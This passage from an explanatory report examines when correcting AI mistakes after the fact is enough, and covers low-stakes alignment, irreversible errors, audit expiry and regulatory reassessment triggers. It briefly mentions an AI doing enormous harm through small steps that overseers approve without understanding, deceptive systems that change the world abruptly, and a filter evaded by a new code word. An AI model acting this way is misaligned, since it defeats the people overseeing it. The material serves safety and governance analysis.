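| Learning from recent examples (Mazzetto and Upfal) | Independent examples whose distribution drifts slowly or rarely jumps | Correct responses to recent examples | Error above the best classifier of its kind of order (dΔ)^(1/3) |
| Conformal prediction weighted by age (Barber and colleagues) | Recent cases resemble the next one | Correct responses to recent cases | Coverage of the next case, minus a weighted sum of distances |
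| Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) | None about the data | The correct response, or at least whether the set missed it, after every case | Average error near the target in the long run, possibly with useless sets |
| Abstention with thumbs (Lee and colleagues) | Thumbs reflect the correct response | Thumbs up or down on each answer given | Error rate among answers at most slightly above target in the long run, possibly with few answers |
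| Random label requests (Skalse and colleagues) | The stream of cases doesn't react to the system | Correct responses to a small random share of cases | Average coverage not far below β in the long run, possibly with large sets |
| Worst-case sets (Ai and Ren) | P(Y\|X) has moved by at most ρ | None, only unlabelled live inputs | Coverage of the next case at the target, if ρ is right |

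## When is it not enough to correct mistakes afterwards?

Most of these guarantees limit an average. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, can keep the error rate close to 10% over 10,000 decisions no matter how the correct responses change. That still allows about 1,000 errors, and the guarantee does not restrict which decisions they affect or when they happen. This hardly matters for song recommendations, but it matters a great deal if a few of the decisions are about deleting the only copy of a hospital's records.

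Suppose that five of the 10,000 decisions are irreversible. If errors occur at random at a rate of 10%, the probability that at least one of the five is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the system is worst at irreversible decisions, it can get all five wrong and still meet its target. Learning from the first mistake might prevent the other four, but it would not restore the records already lost.

Preventing irreversible mistakes through more testing beforehand can require a very large number of test cases. If a system takes 1,000 irreversible actions a year and its owner will accept a 1% chance of any mistake among them, each action needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test cases without a single error. Those cases must also reflect the current rules, since results on cases from before a change are evidence only that the system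 used to be right.

### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), says in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) that learning from mistakes is enough when the stakes are low. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He argues that developers then don't need to anticipate how the inputs will change. The system may do badly for a while after a change, but retraining will adapt it, and the total harm will be small.

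Let T be the number of decisions and ρ the most that a single decision can cost if the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a decision it has made. Christiano's goal is to keep the shortfall, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

```
total:                 ρ k √T
average per decision:  ρ k / √T
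```

His argument for k = 1 runs as follows:

1. Start with a system that makes the right decision every time, and replace its decisions with the real system's, one by one from the first.
2. Each replacement changes the total by the difference in value between the right decision and the real one, given that every later decision is right. That difference is at most ρ.
3. The whole shortfall is the sum of these differences, and retraining on each decision works to reduce that same sum.
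4. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and the ideal system stays the same throughout, a standard theorem keeps the sum within a multiple of ρ√T.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the last step is a conjecture for them. Christiano thinks the conjecture is reasonable and says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

Whether the bound is useful depends on ρ, the cost of the worst decision. With a delay of 100 decisions and a total of a million decisions, the average shortfall is about ρ/10 per decision. That is 10p if the worst decision costs £1, and £1 million if it costs £10 million. In the second case, the system would have to make 10²⁰ decisions to bring the average down to 10p. The delay matters as much as ρ. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of research notes by awestover, suggests a delay of one to three months, in which a system that makes 10,000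 decisions a day would make between 300,000 and 900,000.

The last step also relies on a version of the fixed-conditional premise, because it assumes one ideal system for the whole period. If the correct response to an input changes and the input does not show it, no fixed system is right throughout. Christiano is not worried about a moving target, since similar methods give bounds against a target that is a fixed transformation of the current model, but those bounds only cover a target that moves because the model changes. When changes in the world move the target, the shortfall must grow with the amount of movement, as the error did in Mazzetto and Upfal's results on drift.

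### How low stakes become high

Disaster is possible even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand what it was doing, because they would approve each piece. His argument assumes a good objective, meaning a reliable way to score each decision. He concedes that nobody can compute these scores exactly, since the evidence about some decisions takes years to arrive. With retraining, the system does not have to handle unfamiliar cases well at the first attempt, but whoever scores its decisions has to judge those cases correctly.

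The stakes of a decision can also rise while the system stays the same, as when an attacker registers a package name that a model invented. They can rise, too, when people give larger tasks to a system that has handled small ones well. An estimate of ρ made before release can therefore go out of date, like any other test result.

In a later, more optimistic review posted under Christiano's essay, the reviewer argues that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, and that many accounts of AI risk now depend on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly. The review includes no experiments, and the stale answers and misread policies of 2026 suggest that even correctable errors persist. But the reviewer agrees with Christiano that retraining cannot deal with abrupt, irreversible harm.

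### Alternatives to learning from the error

A developer who cannot afford the first mistake can take the decision away from the system, or make the mistake cheaper.

The system can decline to act. Under concept shift, a model can be very confident in an outdated answer, so a confidence threshold is a poor basis for declining, and the rule should depend on the kind of action instead. Declining also means that some people who would have received a correct answer get none. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version, in which a clinical assistant recommends nothing about a drug interaction until it has the patient's history, medications and allergies. This takes the clinician extra time in every case, including the simple ones.

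Human approval takes a lot of reviewers' time. At two minutes per decision, reviewing 10,000 decisions a day takes 333 hours, the full-time work of about 42 people. If only 50 of those decisions are irreversible, reviewing just those takes less than two hours. The reviewer must also know the current rule and be able to check the system's work. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders examine 16 widely used benchmarks and found that none of the benchmarks scored whether a response helps the user verify it. In their small experiment, a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on this measure from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with every prompt they tried. So an approval step that protects users of one model may do little for users of another.

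Making actions reversible reduces ρ. For example, an agent can move files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days. But this works only if somebody notices the mistake within 30 days, and news of a changed rule may take longer to arrive. The company also has to store data that a customer may have asked it to erase. Some actions cannot be reversed, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

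Delaying actions also helps. If a bank holds each payment for a day, its staff can stop the wrong ones before the money leaves, but the correct payments are a day late too. The situation can change during the wait, which is how GPT-5 failed Gaia2's timed tasks. In an emergency, the delay may do irreversible harm.

Limiting what the system can do sets an upper bound on ρ without anyone having to judge individual decisions. If an agent can spend at most £100 per payment, no single mistaken payment can cost more than that, but ten thousand of them could cost £1 million, so the agent also needs a cap on its total spending. These caps also prevent it from doing larger jobs, which may be the ones its owner most wants done.

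### How long a test result stays valid

Any decision to let a system act alone relies on earlier tests, and these go out of date in two ways. The provider may change the model, or the correct responses may change while the model stays the same. A developer who has kept the old inputs and responses can separate the two by grading both old and new responses against both old and new answer keys. Here is an example with invented error rates:

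| | September's answer key | Today's answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from September | 5% | 12% |
| Responses to the same inputs today | 6% | 13% |

The change in the model added one percentage point, and the change in the correct responses added seven. A developer who reruns the old test with the old answer key sees only the rise from 5% to 6%.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly changes to models make a fairness audit obsolete. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. By the second round, the providers had retired two of the original four models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. Only GPT-4.1 remained under its old name.

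Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts a year apart. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of French over White American names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change survived the strictest correction for multiple tests. When DeepSeek's newer model replaced the old one, the gap in the amount that funded founders received shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an audit of amounts alone would have shown an improvement. But the gap in the share of founders who got funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

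The results are limited because the 2025 data do not record which model answered, and Facchini repeated each model's run only once. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks although the model's name did not change, and it is unclear how much of that rise was ordinary variation between runs. But the bias favored founders from elite universities in all 16 runs of the main comparison, which is why Facchini suggests auditing whole classes of models instead of single models.

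Facchini defines an audit as valid for as long as it is "a true description of what the audited identifier returns". By this definition, only a change in the model can make an audit expire. Facchini therefore holds that the ordinary audit still works for an organisation that runs an open model on its own computers. But an audit also compares the responses with a standard. If a law changed what counts as bias, the frozen model would still give the same responses and the audit's description of them would still be accurate, but its verdict would be wrong.

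Tests of the model alone have a further gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as

```
B = f(M, S, C)
```

where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and the oversight. The clinical assistant that asks for a patient's history and one that answers at once can share the same M, so no test of M can tell them apart. As logic this is hard to dispute. How much it matters in practice is less certain, since their experiment had only 180 transcripts, or 15 for each pairing of model and prompt.

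Their remedy is to collect evidence at the level of the claim, so that a claim about deployment rests on tests of the deployed system. This evidence can also become outdated. The formula describes what the system does, but it includes the rule that makes this behavior acceptable only if someone counts the rule as part of C. A new policy can therefore make a compliant system noncompliant even if M, S and the rest of C stay the same.

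A developer can use the bound on concept shift to set a rough expiry date for a test result. If a system had a 5% error rate in testing, its owner tolerates 7%, and at most 0.5% of live traffic gets a new correct response each month, the result is good for four months. The estimate assumes that the mix of inputs and the model stay the same. It also needs a figure for the monthly change, which few developers have, and a single new law could change enough correct responses in a day to use up the whole margin.

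### What prompts a new assessment

Current rules mostly require reassessment at set intervals, when the model changes, or after harm occurs. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini compared this period with the notice that AI providers promise before withdrawing a model, which ranges from none to six months. In both cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the provider gave three months instead of the six in its own policy. Facchini therefore proposes that a change of model should trigger a new audit, but this would not cover cases where the standard for a correct response changes and the model stays the same.

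The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run light evaluations at trigger points such as the passage of time, more training compute, wider user access or new abilities to act. They also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. These results can lead to a full assessment.

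Developers who sign must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate. The Commission's examples of such reasons include safeguards that have become materially less effective and serious incidents or near misses with similar models. Both can result from a change in the world while the model stays the same, as when a group invents a new code word and a filter becomes less effective. But neither example covers a change in what counts as a correct response, and a developer will notice a weaker safeguard only by checking it against current labels.

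Developers must complete a full assessment before release and again under conditions tied to the Model Report, the document in which they justify the model's release. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they complete the assessment again before updating that report. Monitoring informs the decision to update, and it covers the model's effects as well as its capabilities, so it can detect harm that arises because the world has changed. However, developers may reuse the parts of an old assessment that are "still appropriate". An old test result doesn't show whether the correct answers have changed since the test, so under concept shift someone has to check the answer key before reusing the result.

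Developers' own safety frameworks emphasize capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies have such frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they intend to introduce as their models become more capable. Measures triggered by increased capability will not take effect when a model starts giving outdated medical advice but its abilities haven't changed.

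| Trigger | Would a change in the correct response set it off? |
|---|---|
| A year since the last audit (New York) | Yes, eventually, but the new audit must use the current standard |
| A new or altered model (Facchini's proposal) | No |
| More compute, wider access or new abilities (EU code) | No |
| A serious incident or near miss (EU code) | Only after harm, or nearly |
| Safeguards materially less effective (EU code) | Yes, if it weakens a safeguard and someone measures this |
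| Greater capability (developers' frameworks) | No |

When harm is irreversible, an incident is the weakest trigger for action, because the mistake that the developer wanted to avoid has already happened. The EU code gives developers two to 15 days to file a first report on a serious incident, depending on its severity. These reports are useful to other developers with similar models, who may still have time to act.

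A better trigger would fit well in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes machine learning guidance that requires a safety case to include evidence from the relevant operating conditions, and other work that adds monitoring and fallback behaviour. Zhou also separates changes in the inputs from changes in the desired outputs, and warns that a large shift in behaviour "may require re-assessment or even regulatory notification". However, Zhou's recommended tests include fixed sets of reference questions, which a system passes by repeating the old answers, even if those are no longer correct.

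A safety case could list the outside facts on which each test result depends. The entry for a dosing assistant might read: "These results assume the 2026 guideline; retest when the issuing body publishes a new edition." Someone would have to watch for that edition, which is easy when a known body publishes dated revisions. No such body announces a new code word or a gradual change in what people find offensive. For those changes, the developer needs to regularly collect new labels from people who know the current meaning, and has to limit what the system can do between checks.
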